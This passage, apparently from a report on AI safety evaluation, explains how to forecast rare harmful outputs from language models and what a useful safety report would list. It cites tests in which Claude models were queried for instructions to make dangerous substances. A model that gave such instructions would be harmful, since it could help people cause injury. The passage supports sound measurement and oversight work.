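*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* deals with a different kind of repetition, in which a model answers a very large number of different queries. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad response to n queries is

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the queries are independent draws from the same traffic, the true average of p is enough to compute the expected risk. But a small test may not reveal that average. Suppose one query in 100,000 always gets a dangerous answer and the others never do. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of missing the problem, but 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that gets a dangerous answer.

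*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates the failure probability p of each test query, even when the response is good, and extrapolates from the ten highest values. The method assumes that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 0.1%, then −log p has fallen by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases would give a failure probability of about 2% for the riskiest query in 100,000.

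The researchers tested this on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest ones. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to verify a company's claim that it has halved the risk.

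Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. That would no longer be true if an attacker adapted to the model or a new product attracted different users. Collecting more traffic has limits as well. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

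### What a useful report would list

A safety report can give readers enough information to separate changes in the model from changes in the prompts, the detector or the number of attempts. It would list:

- **The prompt mix.** This means the share of each kind of prompt in the test and in real traffic, along with any traffic that the sample leaves out.
- **Misbehavior rates by stratum.** Each rate needs a confidence interval and the number of attempts per prompt. An overall rate for a fixed mix makes it possible to compare months or models.
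- **Detector errors by stratum and by model.** True and false positive rates should come from human labels, and calibration error should be reported within strata too if the detector gives probabilities.
- **Within-prompt AUROC.** Where each prompt has only one response, the covariate-adjusted area is the closest substitute.
- **A prompt-only baseline.** This is the pooled AUROC of a predictor that never sees the response, such as the one that AQE uses for fabrication.

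Rates by stratum also help customers whose users differ from the average. If 40% of the prompts at a poison-control service were high-risk, the overall rate of 3.9% would be of little use. With the separate rates of 1% and 30%, the service could estimate that 12.6% of its responses would be bad, provided its high-risk prompts resembled those in the report.
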